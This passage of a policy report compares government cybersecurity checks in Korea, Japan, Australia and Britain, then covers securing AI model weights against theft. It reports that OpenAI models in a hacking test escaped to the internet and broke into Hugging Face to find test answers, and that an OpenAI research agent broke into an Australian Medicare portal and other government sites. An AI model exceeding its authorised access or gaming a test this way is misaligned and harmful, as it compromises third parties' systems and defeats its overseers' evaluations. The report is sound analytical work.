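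Grading data looks like a better fit for research, but it moves much of the decision from the network engineer to whoever assigns the grade. Japan has the same difficulty with its confidentiality grades. *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련* (Park, 2026) reports that Korean public bodies were already giving similar data different grades when the NIS began drafting a common guide, which draws on NIST's approach. The NIS promised the guide by the end of 2026. A scientist who wants to use a cloud service has a reason to choose grade O, and a cautious administrator has a reason to put everything in grade S, which would bring back something close to the old rule.

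#### The rollout in late 2026

The N2SF policy took effect in September 2025, but a year later the NIS found that large government IT projects had not applied it. Public bodies spend a little over 6 trillion won a year on IT, and more than 10,000 of their projects need detailed planning. The NIS and the National Information Society Agency, a body under the science ministry, are working out how to build N2SF into the planning and budgeting of large projects. This is probably the most useful step so far, because an institute that has just paid for a separated network will not want to rebuild it.

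The change has no deadline. Park says equipment, contracts and budgets differ too much between public bodies to set a single date. That is reasonable for an institute in the middle of a five-year contract, but it also lets institutes without such a commitment wait indefinitely. Yun Oh-jun, a former NIS deputy director, told the newspaper that few organisations had taken real action, despite the large security incidents of 2025 and 2026.

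The government has budgeted around 6 billion won for seven pilot projects in 2026, a tiny share of total IT spending. In one, the interior ministry is testing how staff can safely use generative AI and the internet from their work computers. Experts told Park that other bodies learn too little from pilots that test a single function. They proposed taking a few important organisations through the whole process, from grading data to recovering from an attack.

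A draft revision of the rules for cloud services would also adopt the three grades and relax several requirements. Providers would have to separate only the systems that hold public data from their commercial business, whereas the rule for medium-grade systems had required them to separate everything. For grades S and O, the data would have to stay in Korea, but operating staff could be abroad if this still allowed Korean security work. Providers could also use internationally certified equipment and AES, the standard encryption method in most of the world.

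### Monitoring

The Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, a state institute best known for its supercomputers, runs a monitoring centre for the science sector that helps institutes monitor their networks. Sensors where each institute's network meets the internet send alerts to the centre. Its analysts sort the alerts, warn the institute concerned and pass serious cases to the National Cybersecurity Centre at the NIS, which can issue warnings to other bodies and investigate.

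Shared monitoring helps small institutes a good deal, because they could hardly staff a night shift of their own. It can also reveal patterns across institutes. If the same foreign server probes a nuclear laboratory on Monday and a shipbuilding institute on Tuesday, the monitoring centre might notice the connection when neither institute would.

Sensors at the edge of a network detect much less of the activity inside it. They can miss an intruder who has a valid password and moves data in small, encrypted batches, and they won't detect a visiting scientist copying files to a drive. Australia's Level Two leaves a similar gap on internal servers.

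The NIS has also begun to check AI systems. It opened an AI security centre in February 2025 and surveyed about 290 public bodies on their use of AI in the first half of 2026. It then selected 17 of those that had asked for a check and began red-teaming their AI systems (attacking them to find weaknesses). A playbook of compulsory security measures for AI in public bodies is due in December 2026.

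### The yearly evaluation

The NIS grades public bodies on their cybersecurity every year (사이버보안 실태평가). It scores them on areas such as staffing, contractor management, fixing vulnerabilities and emergency preparation, and inspectors visit in person. Scores of 60 or below out of 100 are rated "poor", and higher scores have been rated "average" or "excellent".

Digital Today reports that the NIS inspected 152 bodies on site for the 2025 evaluation. Thirty-two public agencies, mostly state companies and similar bodies, were rated excellent, up from 29 the year before, and none was rated poor. Ministries and regional governments did much worse. No central ministry was rated excellent, down from three in 2024, partly because of poor control over unauthorised devices. Six ministries and regional governments were rated poor: Seoul, South Chungcheong Province, the Korea AeroSpace Administration,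 the Korea Communications Commission, and the national agencies for firefighting and for Koreans living overseas.

As reasons, the NIS said that the communications commission lacked dedicated security staff and that Seoul had too few for the size of its systems. It said South Chungcheong had done too little about serious vulnerabilities found in the 2024 evaluation. It also found that many organisations had treated emergency drills as a formality, even after a fire at the government's main data centre in 2025. Central ministries relied on that centre for all their backup and recovery.

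Korea publicly names weak agencies and some of their problems, which makes it a useful test of ASD's argument that naming such agencies would make them targets. The NIS evidently considers that risk acceptable. But four of the six agencies rated poor had also been rated poor the year before, so being named did not quickly improve their ratings.

Financial incentives may work better. The NIS's score also counts towards the yearly management evaluation of state companies and "quasi-governmental" agencies, which affects staff bonuses. In 2026 the weight of that score rose from 0.25 to 0.6 points out of 100, more than the maximum of 0.4 for protecting personal data. The agencies with bonuses at stake did far better in 2025 than the ministries, although the NIS's results have also fed into the ministries' performance reviews since 2009. But state companies may have more money and more freedom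 to hire, so the comparison is weak evidence that the bonuses work.

The NIS plans to replace the three grades with five and to publish details of each body's security organisation, staff and budget. The evaluation covers 153 bodies in 2026. In 2027 it will extend to "other public institutions", local public companies and regional education offices, and in 2028 to bodies that local governments fund and to more than 220 cities, counties and districts. The NIS can hardly send inspectors to all of them. It intends to publish a guide to its criteria and help bodies assess themselves, so Korea may soon have the problem that Australia's auditors found at the National Archives.

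### What the 2024 change meant for institutes

The published results contain no grades for the science institutes under the research council. The closest available evidence is the poor grade of the Korea AeroSpace Administration, which took charge of two of them, the national aerospace and astronomy institutes, in 2024. The agency also came near the bottom of a separate assessment of personal data protection, according to the Asia Business Daily (2026). These results are a bad sign for the two institutes, but the agency's grade does not apply to them, since they have their own networks and staff.

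In January 2024 the finance ministry removed the research council and its science institutes from the official list of public institutions to give them more freedom over pay, hiring and budgets. They had been listed as "other public institutions", a category with lighter management rules than those for state companies.

The NIS can still evaluate government-funded research institutes after their removal from the list of public institutions, because the cybersecurity decree covers them separately, as Ko and colleagues' account shows. The removal did not end a yearly NIS grade, because the institutes had been classed as "other public institutions", which the published evaluation has not included. The finance ministry's management evaluation, with its bonuses, did not apply to them either. The science ministry and the research council supervised the institutes day to day before 2024 and still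 do.

Removing the institutes from the list may start to matter in 2027, when they would otherwise have joined the evaluation with the other public institutions. The NIS will now have to add them separately, and the expansion plan it presented in September 2026 has no category for them. A provincial policy institute could get a public grade in 2028 while a national nuclear laboratory still has none. The NIS has the legal power to prevent this, and grading the institutes' security is compatible with their scientific freedom.

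### Parliament and the state auditor

The National Assembly's science committee questions the institutes in public every autumn. Its members often ask how many attacks an institute has faced, but an institute with better sensors will detect more attacks, and thousands of blocked scans may matter less than one stolen password. The intelligence committee, which oversees the NIS, mostly meets in private, but one of its members disclosed the 2021 intrusion at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute.

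The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, can also examine the institutes, but it doesn't seem to run a regular series of cybersecurity audits like the ANAO's. As a result, Koreans can learn much less than Australians about why a particular research institute failed to patch its servers, though they can learn more about the security of a named ministry in a given year.

### Should an intelligence service do this?

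The main argument for NIS supervision is that the agency knows the attackers. North Korean groups have targeted Korean institutes for years, and an agency that follows those groups abroad may learn which technology they want and how they plan to get it. It can use that knowledge to issue a warning, write a new rule or change the next inspection. A civilian regulator would receive some of the same information, but later and with details removed.

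The NIS also has authority that a technical agency might lack. It answers to the president, and an institute's director is unlikely to ignore its requests for documents. ASD, by contrast, has said it is not a regulator.

Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) writes the security rules, approves the products, and then grades the bodies that follow the rules and use the products. If a required product turned out to be a poor choice, the agency best placed to notice would be the one that had required it. In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate, also an intelligence agency, writes the Essential Eight and warns agencies of threats, while the Australian National Audit Office judges the results. This suggests that an intelligence agency can use its knowledge of attackers to set rules without also grading compliance. Supporters of the Korean system can answer that only the NIS has enough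 expertise to check, which may be true today, but partly because the NIS has held all of these roles.

The NIS discloses more about individual bodies' results than either ASD or IPA, so the usual complaint about its secrecy is less fair for results than for its methods and product decisions, which outsiders can't easily challenge. From the second half of 2027, cloud providers will need only the NIS's approval to sell to public bodies, where they now need the science ministry's certificate as well. The NIS plans a review committee of outside experts to make those decisions more objective, but the committee's effect will depend more on whether it can overrule the agency than on who its members are.

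Distrust of the NIS stems partly from its agents' posting of political comments online before the 2012 presidential election. Fear of giving the agency more power has helped to block a general cybersecurity law. In March 2024 the government amended the cybersecurity decree to let the NIS director track and "neutralise" threats abroad and in North Korea. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, contrasts this with countries that require safeguards such as prior authorisation and parliamentary oversight. The power is aimed at foreign attackers, not Korean laboratories, but the NIS may also hold monitoring data from those laboratories. Scientists may be slower to report a mistake to a spy agency than to a technical help desk.

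Researchers also object that the rules slow them down. The NIS has largely conceded this by replacing uniform network separation and planning shorter product tests. It is also willing to exempt some special cloud services from its checks, including generative AI that handles only open information. But an institute whose ministry has not yet planned for N2SF may keep its old network for years.

The National AI Strategy Committee, which advises the president, criticized Korean security checks in February 2026 for being mostly static and happening only once a year or once per product. It wants public bodies to let well-meaning hackers look for flaws year-round and report them. The NIS and the science ministry are trying this with eight public bodies and seven companies. At a research institute, such testing could include software built in-house, which product approval does not cover, although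 few institutes could fix everything a determined group of hackers would find.

Others want to put a cybersecurity "czar" with real power in charge. The Electronic Times calls for one in a series on national policy that it began in November 2026 with the security industry's association and an academic society. The opening article, *국가 사이버보안 정책, 새 판 짜자* (Park, 2026), argues that AI-based attacks and repeated breaches require more effective policy and a more competitive industry. The association's members sell security products, so they would gain from both. A czar could settle disputes between the NIS and the science ministry, but would still depend on the NIS for most of the government's information about attackers.

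## If an agency reports compliance, how much safer is it?

An agency that reports compliance may not have the controls it claims, or it may have all of them and still be open to the attackers it most needs to stop. Outside checks can reveal missing controls, but few agencies get a thorough one. Fairly good evidence shows that basic controls block common attacks, but the evidence on how many intrusions they prevent in practice is much weaker. Against a foreign intelligence service, these controls mostly add to the effort of getting in.

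### Ways of checking

Governments check compliance through self-assessment, outside audit or supervision by an intelligence service. Britain combines the first two in a scheme called GovAssure.

| Check | Who tests | What they test | What the public learns | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: PSPF report | The agency itself | Compliance with the whole security policy | Combined ratings | A report to the minister and Home Affairs |
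| Australia: ASD survey | The agency itself | Each of the Essential Eight | Combined results | Advice, and practical help for some |
| Australia: ANAO audit | Auditors who report to Parliament | Whether controls exist and work | Findings on named agencies | Recommendations and questions in Parliament |
| Britain: GovAssure | The department, then independent assessors | Critical systems | Combined findings | An improvement plan |
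| Japan: IPA audit | IPA and its contractors | Rules and practice, with penetration tests at some bodies | The number of audits | Advice and perhaps a follow-up |
| Korea: NIS evaluation | Intelligence service inspectors | Staffing, contractors, vulnerabilities and emergency plans | Grades of named bodies | A lower management score, which can reduce bonuses |

An outside tester is of little use if the test consists of reading documents. In 2025, 90 per cent of Australian entities told ASD they had an incident response plan. When the ANAO audited AUSTRAC and Services Australia, it examined whether such plans were well designed, whether staff followed them when investigating incidents, and whether the agencies could recover afterwards. Both agencies did badly on recovery.

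Agencies also cannot report on machines they have forgotten. In 2025 the share of government web servers with effective encryption fell by three percentage points in scans by the Australian Signals Directorate. The directorate attributed this mostly to its improved ability to find badly configured servers, since the settings on the servers it already knew about had not got much worse. A survey would probably have missed the newly found servers, because the people answering it may not have known they existed.

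Penalties make independent testing more important. A Korean state company whose staff bonuses depend partly on its score has a reason to hide problems, but NIS inspections limit how much it can hide.

### GovAssure

Under GovAssure, which began in April 2023, a department identifies its essential services and the critical systems behind them. It then grades those systems against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, which describes outcomes such as being able to detect an intruder. Independent assessors review the evidence and reach their own view, a check that self-assessments did not previously get. The department then draws up a plan to fix the gaps.

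The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the assessors had found significant gaps in the 58 critical systems they examined in 2023–24, including low maturity in several fundamental controls across departments. Departments had presumably given these systems more attention than most, so the findings suggest that the rest are no better protected.

The drawback is that assessors can examine only a few dozen systems a year in some depth, while a survey covers almost the whole government. GovAssure applies to departments and selected arm's-length bodies, and it starts with essential public services. A laboratory that holds valuable data but provides no such service could easily be a low priority.

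### 92 per cent and 22 per cent

In February 2026, the Australian government released two reports on its agencies' security in 2024–25, according to GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026). In the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25*, 92 per cent of entities rated their overall compliance as effective, 8 per cent as moderate and none as low. Technology was the weakest of the six areas, with 79 per cent reporting effective compliance, 17 per cent moderate and 4 per cent low, according to IDM. But only 22 per cent of entities in the Australian Signals Directorate's survey had reached Level Two on all of the Essential Eight.

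Part of the gap could arise because the two sources cover different bodies. The PSPF figures cover 100 non-corporate entities, all of which must reach Level Two. Eight corporate entities also reported voluntarily, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Reporting* page. ASD's survey covered 101 non-corporate entities and 79 corporate entities and government companies, which do not have to reach Level Two and might have lowered the average.

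But this cannot explain most of the difference. Twenty-two per cent of 180 bodies is about 40. Even if all 40 were non-corporate entities, only about 40 of the 101 would have reached Level Two, while 79 of 100 reported effective compliance on technology. So at least about 38 bodies under the mandate must have rated themselves effective on technology without reaching Level Two, which the same policy requires. The true number is higher if any corporate body reached Level Two, as some probably did.

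These agencies may have reported honestly. The technology area of the PSPF also covers planning for the replacement of equipment and having a cybersecurity strategy, so an agency can do well on most of it and badly on the Essential Eight. In contrast, weakness in any one of the eight strategies lowers ASD's overall level. ASD warned that the two sets of results might differ because they use different models. The overall figure of 92 per cent is an even less direct measure of how secure an agency's computers are, since it also covers areas such as the classification of documents.

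Both figures come from self-assessment, so the gap between them does not measure exaggeration either. Agencies told one part of the government that their compliance was effective, but when ASD asked a more exact question, they said they had not reached Level Two. ASD's figure of 22 per cent may itself be too high, given what auditors found when they checked earlier reports. A minister who relied on the PSPF rating alone would get a much more favourable view than the same agencies' more detailed answers support.

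All entities also reported full compliance with the five security directions issued that year, one of which required them to take stock of their technology. In September 2026 the government ordered another stocktake, of legacy systems. The first may have been accurate, but listing old systems doesn't make an agency safer until someone replaces or isolates them.

Home Affairs accepts that self-assessment suffers from "optimism bias" and plans a pilot to verify agencies' answers, starting with those for 2024–25. Parliament's audit committee had already complained of "persistent optimism bias" and called for outside assurance of reports from at least the higher-risk agencies, according to InnovationAus' *govt urged to end reliance on inadequate cyber self assessments*.

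#### Few deep checks

ASD has the skills to verify much of this, but it examines few agencies closely. It carried out seven maturity assessments in 2024–25, and at that rate it would need almost 28 years to assess all 194 Commonwealth entities once. It also gave 26 high-priority entities practical help with their defences, up from 17 the year before, and made short advisory visits in another 39 cases.

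ASD carried out only two threat hunts. It ran 478 targeted scans, up from 365, but these look for a particular serious flaw on internet-facing systems and cover businesses as well as government. ASD also offers a long exercise in which its staff imitate a skilled intruder inside an agency's network and try to avoid detection. This is probably the best available test of how an agency would fare against a foreign state, but ASD does not report how many of these exercises it runs.

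### Do the controls work when agencies have them?

ASD wrote the Essential Eight's predecessor, the Top Four. In the early 2010s the agency, then called the Defence Signals Directorate, made the best-known claim for the Top Four, saying it would have prevented at least 85 per cent of the targeted intrusions the agency responded to. Its analysts judged from real cases whether the four strategies together would have stopped the intruder's technique.

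That is useful evidence of how intruders were getting in at the time, but weaker evidence of how many fewer intrusions a compliant agency would suffer, because an intruder who finds one route blocked may try another. ASD could also count only the intrusions that someone had noticed, and the most careful intruders are the least likely to be noticed. ASD had no comparison group of agencies with the Top Four, and the figure is now well over a decade old.

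In 2015, Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University more systematically tested a similar baseline, Cyber Essentials. This British certification scheme has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and patching. The researchers took 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and assessed how well the controls would protect networks modelled on those of small firms. Without the controls, nothing made any of the vulnerabilities harder to exploit. With them, the networks were wholly or partly protected against more than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities.

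Only the controls changed, so the comparison isolates their effect. But the researchers assumed that the controls were working properly on every machine, which many Australian agencies fail to achieve. They also left out unknown flaws and specially written tools. Their result is good evidence that the five controls work against amateurs and ordinary criminals, but it was not meant to show whether they work against intelligence services.

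Later British evidence comes from real organisations but is harder to interpret. In an evaluation that the British government published in 2024, more than four in five certified organisations said they were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. That is a measure of confidence, and a firm with an undetected intruder may be just as confident as one without. The government has also cited insurance data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 92 per cent fewer claims. (The match with the Australian figure is a coincidence.)

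It is unclear how much of the 92 per cent fall certification caused, because firms that choose to get certified probably take more care in other ways too, and may be smaller or do less risky business. The figure comes without the detail needed to separate these effects. Claims also leave out a lot of espionage, since a victim that never notices its data was copied won't make a claim.

Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, published a more detailed analysis in 2023 that compared what its clients said about their security with their insurance claims. Firms that hardened their systems by switching off unneeded features and tightening settings were about a fifth as likely to suffer an incident as firms that did not. Patching severe flaws within seven days was associated with roughly half the risk. Multi-factor authentication helped noticeably only where firms used it for all their important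 systems and accounts, which fits ASD's rule that the weakest strategy sets the overall level. However, Marsh McLennan's clients had also graded themselves, and careful firms tend to do many things well.

ASD could produce better evidence than any of this for government agencies. It knows which agencies say they have reached Level Two, and it responded to 408 incidents at government entities in 2024–25, so it could compare the rate of serious incidents at those agencies with the rate at the rest, without naming any of them. It would have to adjust for agency size and for good monitoring, which leads agencies to notice more intrusions. The total number of incidents can't show whether reaching Level Two helps. It was 406 the year before, when fewer agencies had reached Level Two, but attacks may have increased since then, and agencies report only some of the incidents they see.

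### Attackers with more resources

States also use easy methods when these work, but a foreign intelligence service has other ways in once an agency has patched its servers.

An intruder may use a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. Patching cannot keep that intruder out, but application control and tight limits on administrator accounts can still make the intruder's next steps harder.

An intruder may also steal the means of logging in. Level Two's phishing-resistant authentication is a strong defence against fake log-in pages, but not against an intruder who takes over a session after the user has logged in or attacks the company that runs the log-in system. In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens and read email at the US State Department and elsewhere. The department could have followed every rule in the Essential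 Eight without stopping them. It discovered the intrusion because it had bought unusually detailed logs and written its own alert for odd behaviour.

Intruders can get in through a supplier's software. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed a tampered update, and the intruders then exploited far fewer of them, including nine US federal agencies. Customers that updated promptly were, if anything, more exposed than those that didn't, because the update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. Prompt patching is still the right policy overall, since tampered updates are far rarer than exploited flaws.

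Evidence from Cyber Essentials or insurance claims therefore can't simply be applied to an institute whose main worry is a foreign state. Compliance closes the easy routes in, so an attacker has to use harder ones. How much safer this makes the institute depends on how badly the attacker wants what it has, and on whether the institute would notice an intruder who took a harder route.

### Patch deadlines and AI

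A patching deadline makes sense only if attackers usually take longer than the deadline to exploit the flaw. The time they need was already shrinking before AI systems became good at hacking. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023.

Shuji Kawaguchi, an analyst at Japan's IPA, argued in July 2026 that users had effectively lost the days or weeks they once had before working attack code circulated, because an advanced AI model can now analyse a flaw as soon as it becomes public and write code that exploits it. He also said that people were discovering too many new flaws to sort by hand, and that vendors had too few security staff to investigate them all and produce patches.

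Both changes weaken a deadline. Suppose an agency's web servers have 15 critical flaws a year, attackers can exploit each one from the day it becomes public, and the agency takes the full 48 hours allowed to patch it. If the flaws don't overlap, the agency is exposed for 30 days a year while complying in full. If AI triples the number of flaws, it is exposed for 90 days. Ordinary workstations have a one-month limit, and Microsoft normally releases Windows patches once a month, so an agency that takes the full month always has some publicly known flaws on its machines.

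An exposed agency will not necessarily be broken into, because attackers still have to find it and choose to attack it, although AI makes that easier too. Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do and to test patches faster. Cutting the 48-hour patching window to, say, 12 hours would help somewhat, but each rushed patch carries some risk of breaking a service, and a research institute with unusual software would run that risk more often than most.

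Kawaguchi, giving a personal view, proposed no longer demanding a perfect score. Each sector would instead concentrate on the flaws that matter most, and organisations would get better information for choosing them. He warned that some round-the-clock services might otherwise have to shut down to install every patch. This is the old argument for risk-based security, and it is stronger when nobody can patch everything in time. But many agencies lack the staff to make these choices well. A reasonable compromise would keep a short, fixed patching deadline for internet-facing systems, allow more judgement for the systems behind them, and reduce the number of internet-facing systems.

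Patching deadlines do not cover a flaw that an AI system discovers. During a test of hacking ability in 2026, OpenAI's models found and used an unknown flaw in another company's software to get onto the internet, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. OpenAI was running the flawed software on its own network but could not have patched it, because the vendor did not know about the flaw.

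### The Medicare portal

The break-in at an Australian Medicare website in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to say whether a baseline would have helped. OpenAI researchers had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to study spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in parliament.

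OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the site, that its agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or log-in details, deleted data or set up lasting access. The government also had no evidence that personal information had been accessed or that the compromise went further, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

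Services Australia is a non-corporate entity, so Level Two was compulsory for it. ASD does not name the agencies in its survey, so there is no public record of whether Services Australia had reached that level. The published accounts also do not establish what kind of flaw the agent used. In September, Jha (2026) noted in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?* that investigators had not yet identified it precisely. In its email, OpenAI described what the flaw allowed but did not say whether a patch existed.

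If the flaw was in a vendor's product and a patch was available, the 48-hour rule might have prevented the break-in. If it was in code the agency or a contractor had written, the deadline would never have started. Stronger log-ins would not have stopped this method, since the agent did not log in. Application control might have limited what the server could run, but that depends on details the agency has not published.

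The agent got in on 19 June, but Services Australia did not learn of it until OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, almost 12 weeks later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. Level Two requires agencies to analyse the logs of internet-facing servers "in a timely manner". Either the logs did not record the intrusion clearly, or nobody recognised it in them. One short session on a busy public website is easy to miss, and OpenAI itself did not record the incident until August.

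The response was also slow. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check. They began to validate the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September, with help from penetration testers. ASD heard about it that day. An agency could have all eight strategies in place and still lose five days, because the Essential Eight sets no time limit for reading a warning from outside.

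The health and welfare institute, a corporate entity outside the mandate, kept the agent out of its non-public data, while an agency under the mandate did not. One agent's results on two different websites are too little evidence to draw conclusions about the mandate. In all, OpenAI's agents got into data on at least five Australian federal and state government sites.

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the statistics had been behind a fence, whereas the country's most sensitive information sits behind a fortress. It is sensible to protect public statistics less than state secrets. Nigel Phair, a former head of the federal police's high-tech crime centre, said in an AAP report published in The Queenslander that the government has neither the time nor the money to secure all its data. The portal was separate from the systems that handle claims and payments, which probably did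 more to limit the harm than anything on the server itself. An intruder who wanted more than statistics would have tried to get from the portal into those systems.

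## What does protecting model weights require?

A laboratory can protect its model weights from ordinary criminals by maintaining good general security, keeping few copies and closely controlling who uses them. To protect them from a foreign state that badly wants them, it also needs isolated networks, special chips, guarded buildings and vetted staff. No laboratory is publicly known to have all of these.

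### An unusual asset

A model's weights store the results of its training in files that can fit on a portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. They need only computers to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than a cent per thousand words, and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which they may be able to infer from the weights.

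Nobody can revoke a stolen model the way an agency can reset a stolen password. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta language model that spread online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

The owner can't simply lock the weights away, because computers need them to run the model. A company needs them for training, research, internal use and serving customers, and it sometimes installs a copy on a customer's premises. A large model usually runs across several chips, and a popular service runs many copies, so there are many machines to defend.

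Some features of model weights make them easier to defend. The files are large, often a terabyte or more, so moving them is slow and easier to notice. Most people who use a model need only its answers, so they never have to read the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect because many engineers must know it, and one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere.

### Five kinds of attacker

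RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and matched each class to a security level. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access logs, multi-factor authentication, regular updates |
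| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few central copies, narrow interfaces, staff screening, expert red teams |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Separate hardware for weights, physical limits on outbound data, protected computation |
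| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Fully isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

The top two levels differ mainly in how much a state wants the weights. The leading countries can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 class. The SL5 definition is also more cautious. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most attacks of its class, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that a system can do the same for its own class.

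RAND lists 38 ways to get closer to the weights, grouped into nine families. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running malicious code, stealing log-ins, breaking the system that checks log-ins, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with machine-learning software or training an imitation on the model's answers. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and the use of people inside the organisation.

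Strong defenses against one family of attack methods do not make up for weak defenses against another. Even a short patching deadline mainly addresses one of the 38 methods, and it does not protect against an engineer who takes a bribe.

The experts rated each method against an average technology company with SL1 security. They gave a criminal group or an ordinary state operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success with bribes or extortion, and a top-priority state operation more than 80 per cent. For getting a spy hired, they gave criminals a chance of 20 per cent or less, and a top-priority state operation again more than 80 per cent. "Success" means useful progress towards the weights, not the whole theft. These figures are averaged opinions, and the experts disagreed far more about spies, suppliers and break-ins than about ordinary hacking. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because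 the most capable states' operations often stay secret for years.

### Fewer copies, fewer people

At SL2, researchers may still copy weights between servers, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest remaining risks. SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. The laboratory keeps the weights in a few central places, and staff can't make their own copies. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that each copy should need approval from several others.

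Other staff use the model through narrow interfaces. For most purposes, an interface can simply accept text and return text. Reviewers have to check every interface carefully, because a function that returns a single weight may look harmless, but someone could copy the model by running it billions of times. At least two people approve any change to the code around the weights, and the laboratory monitors for unusual traffic.

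SL3 also requires an insider programme, with background checks for all employees and repeated screening for those with access. The red team gets the source code and an employee's log-in so it can test what a dishonest employee could do. The laboratory also needs two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

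At SL4, the weights are kept on physically separate equipment, and every connection to the outside passes through simple hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. The laboratory also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. An intruder who controls the server would see only encrypted weights. RAND envisions a security team of about 100 people that can veto product decisions and regularly tests the defenses by trying to smuggle weights out.

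At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run the model but have no way to output its weights. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, keep their most important encryption keys in similar devices. RAND knew of no such devices built for AI models.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also doubted that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are informed proposals that nobody has tested against the attackers they are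 meant to stop.

### How long a theft takes

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to get them out. The time needed is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte file takes about nine days to transfer at 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections, and about two and a half years at 100 kilobits a second. By then the model may be out of date, and the defenders will have had much longer to notice the theft.

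A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works even if the defenders never notice a theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever method they used. Few other security measures offer such a firm guarantee. But the limit has to be in hardware, such as a cable or device that cannot carry more, because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting.

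#### Compression

A thief may not need the full weight file. RAND judges that a copy with only four bits per weight, instead of the common 16, could still work well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to do some retraining afterwards could shrink a model at least 16-fold with little loss of quality.

| What the thief sends | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 kilobits a second |
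|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1 terabyte | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| A quarter, 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| A sixteenth, 62.5 gigabytes | 14 hours | 58 days |

Brown and colleagues got the 16-fold result on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. They found signs that larger models compress even better, but did not fully test how well those models worked after compression. A cautious laboratory would set its limit for a much smaller file than the one on its servers. In 2024, RAND advised laboratories to assume a file at least ten times smaller, and the newer result suggests that ten may be too low.

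#### Splitting and carrying

A limit has to cover the total across all connections, because a thief could get around a per-connection limit by using many of them. Individual quotas have the same weakness. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could remove 50 gigabytes a month, enough to take a quarter-size copy of the model in five months. A thief may also be content with part of a model, since many large models consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

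An outbound limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The upper security levels therefore ban phones and storage devices near the weights and disable USB ports. At SL5, nobody may be alone with the equipment. A stricter network limit makes the laboratory depend more on these physical rules, because it may have to use drives for its own large transfers.

#### Paying customers

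How much an outbound limit restricts a laboratory depends on how much data the laboratory needs to send out. For SL4, RAND suggests a yearly total of about 5 per cent of the size of the weights, which is 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, as Brown and colleagues assume, one site could serve only about 4,600 people within that limit. If each user also wanted a picture and half an hour of speech, the site would have to send each person about a thousand times as much data.

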